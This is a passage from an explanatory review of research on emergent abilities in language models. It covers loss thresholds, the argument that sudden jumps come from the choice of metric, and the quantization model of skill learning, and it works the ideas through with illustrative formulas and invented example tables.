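Wei and colleagues say there are few compelling explanations for why abilities appear at a threshold of scale, but they suggest some. The number of layers a network needs may grow at least in proportion to the number of sequential reasoning steps in a problem. Answering questions about the world may require enough parameters to store the facts. In a blog post, Wei also asks whether models learn component skills that together let them solve harder problems.

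Suppose that finding mate takes three skills, that each succeeds independently at the rate shown, and that the model finds mate only when all three succeed:

| Parameters | Tracks the board | Knows the legal moves | Sees that the king cannot escape | Finds mate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion | 70% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 billion | 90% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 billion | 95% | 95% | 50% | 45% |
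| 100 billion | 98% | 98% | 90% | 86% |

The final column stays at zero while two of the skills improve, then jumps only because the third skill also appears abruptly. If that skill's rates were 2%, 5%, 15%, 50% and 90%, the model would find mate 0.6%, 2.8%, 12%, 45% and 86% of the time. This curve is steep but has no threshold, and anyone who had measured the three skills separately could have predicted it. The argument explains why a task can lag behind its components, but not why the last component appears suddenly.

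Experiments directly support the idea that some tasks need a minimum number of layers. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to count upwards from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 items, then tested them on sequences of 60. Models with one layer were nearly perfect at the trained lengths, but all of them failed at 60, however wide the layer was. Most models with two layers succeeded at 60. In a similar test of addition, the minimum size for success was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, because the outcome also depended on the random seed.

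### A threshold in loss

Model size is a poor guide to when an ability will appear. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Wei and colleagues had anticipated the problem and suggested plotting abilities against a model's perplexity, the exponential of its loss.

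Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and evaluated them on twelve tasks about every 43 billion tokens. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese translation. Scores plotted against loss followed the same curve for all three model sizes.

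They therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss. A standard scaling law connects this to the older definition. For a fixed amount of training text, a model with N parameters has a loss of

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to data. If an ability appears once the loss falls to η, the model size needed is

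N* = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

With η = 2.2 and invented values of L∞ = 1.7, N₀ = 0.5 billion and α = 0.25, the threshold is 8 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model has a loss of 2.29 and performs at chance, while a 16-billion-parameter model has a loss of 2.12 and performs above chance. If more training text lowers L∞ to 1.6, the threshold falls to about 3.9 billion parameters, so the 4-billion-parameter model has the ability.

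This version of the view is therefore consistent with small models outperforming large ones. Du and colleagues also addressed the objection that jumps come from scoring answers as simply right or wrong. They found the same threshold on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, and concluded that such metrics "cannot eliminate the observed tipping point".

However, the curve they found bends at a loss of 2.2, and scores rise gradually below that. The result therefore supports a threshold but not a sudden jump to competence. The four tasks are also less independent than they seem, since two contain the same problems in different languages and the other two are similar exams.

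Other studies have found loss thresholds. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examined six BIG-Bench tasks chosen for their breakthrough pattern and found that scores rose sharply once perplexity fell below 8, a loss of about 2.1. The closeness to 2.2 may be a coincidence, because loss depends on the text and on how it is divided into tokens. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models learned to recall and continue sequences they had seen earlier in their input. Larger models needed fewer training examples, but models of all sizes acquired each skill at about the same loss, except that the smallest acquired one skill at a slightly higher loss.

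Loss does not always predict ability when the training data differ. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models had matching perplexity but very different abilities. A loss threshold measured on one body of text may therefore not apply to another.

### Is it all in-context learning?

Many of these tests use few-shot prompts, which give the model several solved examples before the question. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from such examples without any change to the weights. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Lu and colleagues argue that in-context learning accounts for most supposedly emergent abilities. According to Berti and colleagues, the study tested four model families on 22 tasks, and without examples in the prompt, the models did barely better than chance on all but two.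 One relied on memorised knowledge of Hinduism, and the other was the test of grammar with nonsense words.

Berti and colleagues reply that newer models are far more capable, citing a score of 87.7% by OpenAI's o3 on PhD-level science questions. But a high score does not show how a model reached its answers. A better reply is that the argument leaves fewer abilities to explain but does not show that the remaining one grows smoothly.

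All four of Du and colleagues' threshold tasks used examples in the prompt, and all four tasks without examples improved from the start, as Lu and colleagues might expect. But the four other tasks with examples also improved from the start, including an English reading test in much the same multiple-choice format as MMLU. In-context learning may be necessary for the threshold tasks, but it cannot be the only thing that the models lacked above a loss of 2.2. Du and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the tasks explains why only some showed a threshold.

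### Emergence in complex systems

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object to using the word "emergence" for abilities that appear at a threshold of scale. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when a simpler, higher-level description can predict a system's behaviour without the details of its parts. The property need not appear abruptly. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and total mass to predict how it flows, without tracking each molecule. A language model would show emergence in this sense if it formed compact internal variables that explained its behaviour without reference to individual weights.

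By this standard, a jump in test scores is weak evidence of emergence. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program may work only once its last component is in place, yet nobody would call its sudden success emergent. The same point applies to the component-skills argument. They do accept a sharp fall in loss as a possible case of emergence when it coincides with new syntactic structure inside the network, a pattern that Chen and colleagues reported in BERT.

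The objection does not refute Wei and colleagues' claim, since they defined emergence by what observers could have predicted from smaller models. But it means that a jump in scores cannot be treated as evidence that a network has reorganised itself. Berti and colleagues accept this and propose finding an internal mechanism that tracks the ability, then intervening on it to see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers have done this for only a few of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued.

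### Recent evidence

The strongest new support for the view comes from an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), described by Berti and colleagues. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and measured how many of the facts models learned. They found sharp transitions as they increased the model's size or the share of biographies, and the transitions remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy. Below a critical share, models memorised almost nothing, even after training on each fact thousands of times. The proposed explanation is that a model has limited capacity, which training uses for whatever reduces the loss most. On this account, a small model uses its capacity for the web text, and only a larger model has enough left to learn the biographies. Unlike the component-skills argument, this explains why a single kind of knowledge might appear abruptly.

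*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines emergence mathematically, as the behaviour a model approaches as its data, size and training steps grow without limit. The theory gives conditions on a network's layers under which this limit exists. It does not identify a finite size at which an ability such as addition should appear, so it gives little support to the threshold view.

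According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition with size on any of them. This counts against a single parameter threshold that applies to all models. It is weaker evidence against thresholds in general, because the models came from many developers and had different training data. If each model family acquires an ability suddenly but at a different size, such as 7 billion parameters for one and 30 billion for another, the average across families will rise gradually.

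## The view that sudden jumps come from the choice of metric

A test score depends on the scoring rule as well as on the model. According to the metric view, many of the jumps in score seen as models are scaled up come from rules that give no credit for nearly correct answers, while the models improve smoothly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes the best-known case for this view. It accepts that scores jump, but denies that the jumps show a sudden change in what the models produce. The BIG-Bench paper had already reported that accuracy on a task could rise abruptly without an abrupt change in the loss.

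### From smooth loss to a jump in accuracy

The argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that loss falls smoothly as models grow. Suppose that the loss per token follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. By the definition of loss, the probability of the correct token is then

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that a test uses exact match, a rule that gives credit only if all n tokens of the answer are right. If the model gets each token right independently of the others, its score is about pⁿ. The expected number of wrong tokens is n(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. Here are the results for ten-token answers, with invented values of c = 48 million and α = −0.5:

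| Parameters | Loss per token | p | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 0.69 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 1 billion | 0.22 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 4.3 billion | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 18 billion | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 476 billion | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Between the first two models, p rises by 30 percentage points and exact match by only 11, while between the second and the fourth, p rises by 15 points and exact match by 49. When answers are longer, the rise in exact match happens at a larger model size. With fifty-token answers, the 18-billion-parameter model would score 8% and the largest model 61%.

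The exact-match curve is steep but continuous. Schaeffer and colleagues say it also looks like a jump because there are few large models, which leaves gaps in the curve, and because the test set is small. On a test with 100 questions, no score between 0% and 1% is possible, so the smallest model in the table would usually score zero. It would need about 3,100 questions to have a 95% chance of getting at least one right.

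### Where the formula fails

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens of an answer are not independent. One missed carry can make several digits wrong, so errors cluster and the share of entirely correct answers is higher than pⁿ. If every answer's tokens were either all right or all wrong, exact match would equal p, and the smallest model in the table would score 50%, not 0.1%.

The formula also treats every token as equally hard, an assumption Schaeffer and colleagues call "empirically false". Suppose a model gets each of nine tokens right 99% of the time, but the tenth, which depends on a carry, only 10% of the time. Its average accuracy per token is 90%, so the formula predicts an exact-match score of 35%. Multiplying the actual probabilities gives 9%. Schaeffer and colleagues defend the formula as an approximation that produces curves like the published ones.

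### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each model was shown two solved examples, then asked to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. When answers were scored by exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased.

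Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. If the answer is 6912, an output of 6812 needs one edit but scores zero under exact match. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

They also generated more test questions while keeping the strict rule. With the larger test sets, even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as pⁿ predicts.

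The result from larger test sets is more convincing than the evidence for smoothness, because it shows that small models had some ability even by the original standard. The evidence for smoothness comes from only four models, the largest of which is 26 times the size of the next.

### The survey of BIG-Bench metrics

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most of the other models said to have emergent abilities, so they analyzed published results. They reasoned that a real jump in ability should appear under every reasonable metric. For each combination of task, metric and model family in BIG-Bench, they calculated the breakthroughness score, which is high when one step in model size accounts for most of the improvement. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in Wei's hand-made list appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice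 grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model assigns the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

These counts make the case look stronger than it is. Several of the 39 metrics measure social bias, where nobody would expect an ability to appear. The 92% figure also needs to be compared with the share of all BIG-Bench results that used those two metrics. If that share were also about 92%, the figure would be no evidence that the metrics cause jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and that the other metrics on those tasks showed no jump.

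"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" adds that some jumps may be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which gives roughly 88,000 combinations, though the paper puts the total at about a million. With that many curves, some will probably jump by chance.

For Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public, they also replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest, so a lower score is better.

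### Making jumps on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities in image models, so they tried to create some by changing the metric. They trained autoencoders of various sizes, which are networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The average error fell smoothly as network size increased. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, a "reconstruction ability" appeared abruptly.

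"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also tests networks that classify handwritten digits and characters. Accuracy on single images rose smoothly with network size, but a jump appeared when the networks got credit only for classifying every image in a small set correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics caused the jumps in language models.

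Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, calculated how large the effect can be. Suppose the error rate on each part of an answer falls as a/λ^β, where λ is scale and a and β are positive constants. A model may then need up to k^(1/β) times the scale to get the same score on a test that requires k correct parts as on a test that requires one. With ten parts and β = 0.5, the upper limit is 100 times the scale, and a score of 50% requires about 56 times.

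They also tested current language models on problems whose answers have several parts. Exact match stayed near zero until a single model succeeded, while a graded score rose smoothly. Only one model was past the jump, so the test gives little evidence about the shape of the curve after it.

### A smooth score can hide a jump

Averages can also hide sudden changes that exact match reveals. The model described earlier gets nine tokens right 99% of the time and the tenth only 10% of the time. If a slightly larger model has learned to carry and gets the tenth token right 90% of the time, the average over all ten tokens rises only from 90% to 98%, but exact match rises from 9% to 82%.

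Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each answer by the largest loss on any of its tokens. This score is continuous but depends only on the token the model predicts worst. They still found sharp differences between runs with different seeds when they used it.

A continuous score can also improve when a model has learned nothing about the task. Du and colleagues raise this objection to the LaMDA result. Suppose that a test has four options, each equally often correct, and that a model gives the same probabilities whatever the question:

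| Probabilities for A, B, C, D | Accuracy | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 25% | 1.50 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 25% | 1.02 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 25% | 0.78 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 25% | 0.75 |

The Brier score improves steadily down the table because the model becomes less overconfident, but the model never learns to answer a question. Only a score below 0.75 would show any knowledge.

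Du and colleagues apply this test to the four LaMDA tasks. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options, which would put the score for guessing between 0.16 and 0.25. If so, only the largest model did better than guessing, and the results again show a sudden jump. The division is their conjecture, but Schaeffer and colleagues' own definition also gives a guessing score of 0.25 for questions with two options.

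The loss on the correct option has a similar flaw. It can fall because a model assigns higher probability to all four options as plausible English, even if the model is no better at choosing between them. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* found that this loss improved smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues point out that the loss on the incorrect options was falling too, and that the two losses separated only near the end of training. Wei and colleagues had seen the same pattern across model sizes.

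### When the user needs the whole answer

An account number with one wrong digit is useless for transferring money, so usefulness need not rise smoothly when the number of correct digits does. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) similarly argues that the gap between the United States and China may be growing on one metric and shrinking on a closely related one, and that the right metric depends on how usefulness changes with measured capability.

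Partial credit is also an imperfect guide to whether the final answer is right. *RusFinChain* (2026), a benchmark of financial reasoning in Russian, compared several ways of scoring the reasoning steps in 8,100 model responses. The best graded score correlated at 0.48 with a correct final answer, compared with 0.39 for a similar score with a hard cutoff.

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric depends on what people want, and say they know of no research on whether human judgement has thresholds. Their claim is about why scores jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also interprets them as saying that researchers may use discontinuous metrics, but should not call an ability unpredictable if another metric would have made it predictable.

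If p rises smoothly and usefulness depends on p¹⁰, a sudden gain in usefulness doesn't require a sudden change inside the model. This answers the objection as far as the cause is concerned, but the gain is still real, and anyone deciding whether a model can do a job, or help with something dangerous, has to plan for it.

### Tasks that stay abrupt

Some tasks show a jump even under continuous metrics, as MMLU and C-Eval did in Du and colleagues' study. The Brier score improved before the models reached the loss threshold, but it was no better than the 0.75 expected from guessing.

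*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) tested 56 models trained with different amounts of compute. It used a continuous score that depends only on the correct option's share of the probability given to all the options, and ignores how the rest is split among the wrong ones. On this score, performance improved smoothly on a BIG-Bench test of questions in Persian but still rose sharply on MMLU and an arithmetic test. Arithmetic performance therefore rose smoothly in Schaeffer and colleagues' test but abruptly in this one, though the models and question formats differed.

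Wu and Lo then sorted the questions by difficulty. On the easiest ones, models first improved with scale, then got worse, then improved again. On the hardest, they first got worse and then improved. These invented scores show how the two trends can cancel out:

| Training compute | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 units | 46 | 14 | 30 |
| 100 units | 42 | 18 | 30 |
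| 1,000 units | 60 | 30 | 45 |

The average stays flat and then jumps, although performance on both groups of questions changes throughout. One hard MMLU question asks which way heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models tended to overlook the negation and gave the correct option the lowest probability of the four. Wu and Lo suggest that models can get worse on such questions as they get better at answering the same questions without the negation.

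The pattern may be partly an artefact of how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They defined difficulty by the scores of the models below the jump, so a question that those models got right by luck counts as easy. Other models would then tend to do worse on it.

Averaging over different kinds of question hides earlier change, so defenders of the metric view can fairly say that this is still a measurement problem. But switching to a continuous metric does not solve it. Scores on easy questions also turn upwards near the level of compute at which overall accuracy jumps, and averaging does not explain that change.

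A separate reply to this view draws on changes during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked several continuous properties of the text that small models produced, including word length and vocabulary, and found that they changed abruptly at the same point. This agreement makes it less likely that the changes are an artefact of one metric. However, the measures all describe the same text, so they are not independent evidence. The changes also occurred within training runs, not across model sizes.

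*Understanding AI from the Inside*, reviewing the dispute in November 2026, concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves write that some abilities may appear abruptly while others only seem to, and that nothing in their paper rules out emergent abilities in language models. The evidence from MMLU counts against the stronger claim, often misattributed to them, that all such jumps are mirages.

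### A smooth curve in hindsight is not a forecast

Schaeffer and colleagues describe improvement under continuous metrics as "predictable". A news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) made the stronger claim that "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable".

The GPT-3 experiment does not show this, because Schaeffer and colleagues already had the outputs of all four models when they drew the smooth curve. To forecast the largest model's performance, they would have had to choose the metric in advance, fit a curve to the three smaller models and extrapolate it to the largest. A researcher who already knows the results can often find some metric on which they look smooth, but there may be no way to know beforehand which metric that will be.

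Forecasters must also convert a predicted smooth score into the score people care about, and the conversion magnifies errors. Suppose a forecaster expects p to lie between 0.93 and 0.97 in the next model. The exact-match score would then lie between 48% and 74% for ten-token answers, and between 3% and 22% for fifty-token answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues predicted that larger test sets would reveal above-chance accuracy in small models, and that accuracy would fall geometrically with answer length. Both predictions could have failed, and both held, but they concern how metrics behave, not how well an untested model will perform. Their practical advice is more modest than their main claim. They say that continuous metrics are "probably better" for forecasting, and that anyone who prefers a strict metric may need a lot of test data.

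Wu and Lo note that most earlier methods for predicting sudden jumps included models that had already passed the jump. They fit their own method only to models below the jump, but they located the jump from the full results.

### What a claim of emergence should now pass

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends several checks in addition to replotting the data with a continuous metric. Researchers should separate questions by difficulty, vary the prompts and remove solved examples from them, and then look for evidence of a mechanism inside the model. The table combines these checks with those that follow from the work of Schaeffer, Du and their colleagues.

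| Check | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Use a continuous score, and compare it with the score for guessing | the jump came from all-or-nothing scoring, or the smooth gain came from lower overconfidence |
| Add test questions | small models had some ability that the test was too small to detect |
| Count how many tasks and metrics the researchers searched | the jump may be due to chance |
| Separate easy questions from hard ones | opposing trends cancelled out in the average |
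| Vary the prompts, and test without solved examples | larger models were only better at using the prompt |
| Find an internal change that comes before the jump, then disable it and restore it | the jump has no connection with the proposed mechanism |

The first check also applies to tests of grammar such as BLiMP.

The last check is the hardest but the most informative. Zhao notes that a metric and a mechanism can both contribute to the same jump. A model might learn several skills gradually, combine them in a new internal circuit, and then start passing an all-or-nothing test. Replotting the scores could not separate these causes, but disabling the circuit would show whether the ability depends on it.

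GPT-3's jump in arithmetic fails the first two checks. The evidence for the jump on MMLU is much stronger. It remains under continuous scores, it is clear when compared with the score for guessing, and the test has 14,042 questions. But Du and colleagues included solved examples in every MMLU prompt, and Wu and Lo found that the flat average hid opposing trends. Neither study identified a change inside the models that caused the rise.

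## The view that smooth progress is the sum of many small jumps

Some researchers propose that a model learns each skill suddenly, and that its progress looks smooth because the loss averages over a huge number of skills learned at different times. Visible jumps, such as the formation of syntactic attention in BERT, would then be the few large enough to notice. This is nearly the reverse of the metric view, which holds that models improve smoothly and strict scoring makes their progress look sudden.

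### Adding up S-curves

An S-curve is flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Suppose that a model learns five skills, each of which removes one unit of loss. The loss that remains from a skill at step t is

1 / (1 + e^((t − m)/2,000))

where m is the step at which the model has half learned the skill. If the five midpoints are at steps 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000, the losses are:

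| Step | Skill A | Skill B | Skill C | Skill D | Skill E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.92 |
| 15,000 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 25,000 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 35,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 45,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 55,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

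The model learns most of each skill within 10,000 steps, yet the total falls by about one unit per row. Between rows the total is slightly wavy, because it falls nearly twice as fast at a midpoint as halfway between two midpoints. If the model learned hundreds of skills at irregular times, the waves would be too small to see.

Real networks can show this pattern. In a task called sparse parity, a network receives a string of bits and must say whether the number of 1s in a few fixed positions is odd or even, without being told which positions matter. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 such tasks at once, some much more common than others. The loss on each task dropped suddenly at its own time, while the average loss fell smoothly. The fall in the average was 22.6 times as broad as the fall on the median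 task. The experimenters could plot each task separately because they had built the tasks, but nobody has a list of the skills that ordinary text requires.

### Why a single skill might follow an S-curve

A skill may depend on several parts that are of little use until all of them work. An attention head, for example, has four matrices that together determine which words it draws on and what information it passes along. If one of them is far off, improving the others barely helps.

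The simplest example uses two vectors. Let a and b be fixed vectors, and let the target be the matrix abᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is aᵢbⱼ. A matrix of this form has rank one. The model approximates it with xyᵀ, and training adjusts x and y to reduce the loss ½‖abᵀ − xyᵀ‖², which is half the sum of the squared errors. Gradient descent then moves x in the direction

(b·y) a − (y·y) x

The first term pulls x towards a with strength b·y, which measures how well y already matches b. The rule for y is the same, with x and y swapped and a and b swapped. Random vectors with many dimensions barely match their targets, so both pulls are weak at the start. The second term shrinks the parts of x that point the wrong way, which lowers the loss a little before the loss plateaus. As x gets closer to a, the pull on y gets stronger, and as y gets closer to b, the pull on x gets stronger, so both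 speed up until they approach their targets.

If a and b have length 1, and only the correct parts of x and y remain and are equal in size, the product p of those parts grows at the rate 2p(1 − p), so it follows an S-curve. The loss is (1 − p)² times its value at p = 0. If p starts at 0.0001, the loss is 99% of that value at time 2, 59% at time 4 and 0.3% at time 6. A model that has to learn only the vector a has no early plateau, because its error shrinks at a constant percentage rate from the start.

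The plateau also depends on the target being simple. When the target combines many rank-one matrices, random starting vectors already match some of it, and the model learns different parts at different times. In simulations with 100 dimensions, a full-rank target produced no plateau under plain gradient descent, but it did produce one under Adam, a common training algorithm. The example shows how small, steady weight updates can produce a sudden jump, but it doesn't show that every skill must be learned in a sudden jump.

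*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes a similar build-up in models trained on algorithmic problems. The models gradually formed internal features while still performing poorly, then suddenly mastered the whole task.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used the idea to explain why loss falls as a power law when models grow. They call the basic units of knowledge and skill "quanta", after Max Planck's packets of energy. In their theory, a model has either learned a skill or not, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. The share of tokens that require the k-th most used skill is

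p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that every token requires exactly one skill, and that the loss on a token is 1 before the model learns the skill and 0 afterwards. After n skills, the average loss is the share of tokens whose skill is still missing:

L(n) = p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ≈ n^−α / (α · ζ(α+1))

For α = 1, ζ(2) is about 1.645, so p_k = 0.608/k² and the loss is approximately 0.608/n:

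| Skills learned | Share of tokens needing the latest skill | Exact loss | 0.608/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 0.392 | 0.608 |
| 10 | 0.61% | 0.058 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 0.0061% | 0.0060 | 0.0061 |
| 1,000 | 0.000061% | 0.00061 | 0.00061 |

After the first few skills, learning ten times as many skills reduces the remaining loss to about a tenth. Learning the hundredth skill reduces the loss from 1 to 0 on the tokens that need it, but lowers the average loss across all tokens by only 0.00006.

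If every skill uses the same number of parameters, the loss falls as N^−α with model size N. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the loss falls more slowly with the amount of text D, as D^−α/(α+1), because rare skills require much more text. With α = 1, halving the loss requires twice the parameters but four times the text. The theory predicts the same slower rate for training steps. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory is accurate for model size but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with training steps. That paper proposes a "domino" model, in which finishing one skill sets off the learning of the next, but does not present it as a full description of scaling either.

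Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on 500 parity tasks. The average loss followed power laws in network size, data and training steps, while the loss on individual tasks fell abruptly. The theory was harder to test on language, where they measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. Across the six smallest models, the loss fell with network size N as N^−0.083. They left the largest model out of the fit because it did not follow the trend.

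An exponent of 0.083 implies that the frequency of the kth most common skill should fall as k^−1.083. To check this, Michaud and colleagues looked for skills in 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, meaning that training on them would push the weights in similar directions. Many of the groups were coherent, including one for continuing a numerical sequence. The group sizes fell roughly as k^−1.24, and they estimated the uncertainty in the exponent at 0.2 or more.

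The prediction is within that range, but the range is very wide, with α anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. At the upper end, halving the loss would take about five times as many parameters, and at the lower end more than 30 million times as many. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the groups often do not correspond to skills a person would recognise, and that the theory typically treats skills as independent.

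Minniti and colleagues drop the assumption that skills are independent. In their theory, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by how often the skill is useful. Computing x⁸ is much easier for a network that has learned to square numbers, because it can square three times. In their parity experiments, networks generally learned frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between a task's frequency and the time taken to learn it. When one task was a component of another, networks learned the component first if the two were about equally common. If the composite task was five times as common, they mostly learned it first. So the order in which skills appear can depend on the data even when the skills are the same.

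### Tokens that need one skill or several

Michaud and colleagues borrow two terms from genetics. A monogenic token depends on one skill, so its loss falls in a single jump. A polygenic token depends on several, so its loss falls each time the model learns one of them.

An experiment by Minniti and colleagues shows the second pattern clearly. They combined pairs of parity tasks so that the answer was 0 only if both parities were 1. A network that has learned only how often each answer occurs has a loss of 0.81 bits. Once it has learned one parity, it can determine the answer when that parity is 0, which is half the time. Otherwise both answers are equally likely, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. On one of the combined tasks, the measured loss levelled off near 0.5 bits, then fell sharply when the network learned the other parity.

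With many skills per token, the steps would merge into a smooth curve. This could also explain why some BIG-Bench scores rise steadily with scale while others jump. A task's score would rise steadily if its skills are far apart in the order of learning, and jump if they are close together or the task needs only one.

The Pythia models' loss dropped at a single model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret this as a sign that most tokens are polygenic, meaning that several learned skills help predict them. They acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth than to suppose that most tokens depend on many hidden jumps. They also had only one run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

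Noise is a less likely explanation for jumps during training, because the token loss curves that Chang and colleagues studied recurred across seeds. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) fitted S-curves to the losses of individual tokens and reports brief drops at widely different times. It displays 50 curves, five from each of ten successive stretches of training. They show that in each stretch, the loss fell sharply for some tokens, but they don't show how common such tokens are, because the curves were chosen for their strong signal.

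### Separating the jumps with POLCA

If predicting a token depends on several skills, its loss alone doesn't show when the model learned each one. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore split each token's loss into parts, using a method called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). POLCA treats training as movement through a space with one dimension for each weight, and estimates how much of the change in a token's loss came from movement along each of several chosen directions.

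To choose the directions, they stop at regular checkpoints and find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply. Each new direction must be perpendicular to the earlier ones. When training moves the weights from θ_t to θ_(t+1), the change in the loss of token x along direction v is approximately

(v · ∇L(x)) × (v · (θ_(t+1) − θ_t))

The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along v, and the second is how far the weights moved along v. The full method adds a small correction for curvature. Suppose the slopes along two directions are −2 and 1, and the weights move by 0.10 and 0.05. Moving along the first direction lowers the loss by 0.20, and moving along the second raises it by 0.05. The token's ordinary loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.15.

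Adding up these changes over training gives each token one curve per direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues discard directions along which the average loss rose. Within each remaining direction, they discard the tokens whose own loss rose and cluster the others by the shape and timing of their curves. A token can belong to different clusters in different directions, so the method can detect more than one skill per token.

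**Arithmetic.** The first test of POLCA used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. The skills needed for this task are known. The model must handle each digit position and must also carry, as in 346 + 127, where 6 + 7 adds 1 to the tens. Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions, but not the carries. In the best cluster for carrying, only 51% of the digits involved a carry, compared with about 47% of tens and hundreds digits in sums of random numbers.

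With POLCA, the best cluster was 97% carries and contained 74% of the relevant carry digits, excluding digits the clustering program marked as outliers. An older method, which assigns loss changes to individual weights instead of general directions, reached 79% carries. Of the two leading directions in POLCA, one picked out the thousands digit and the other carrying.

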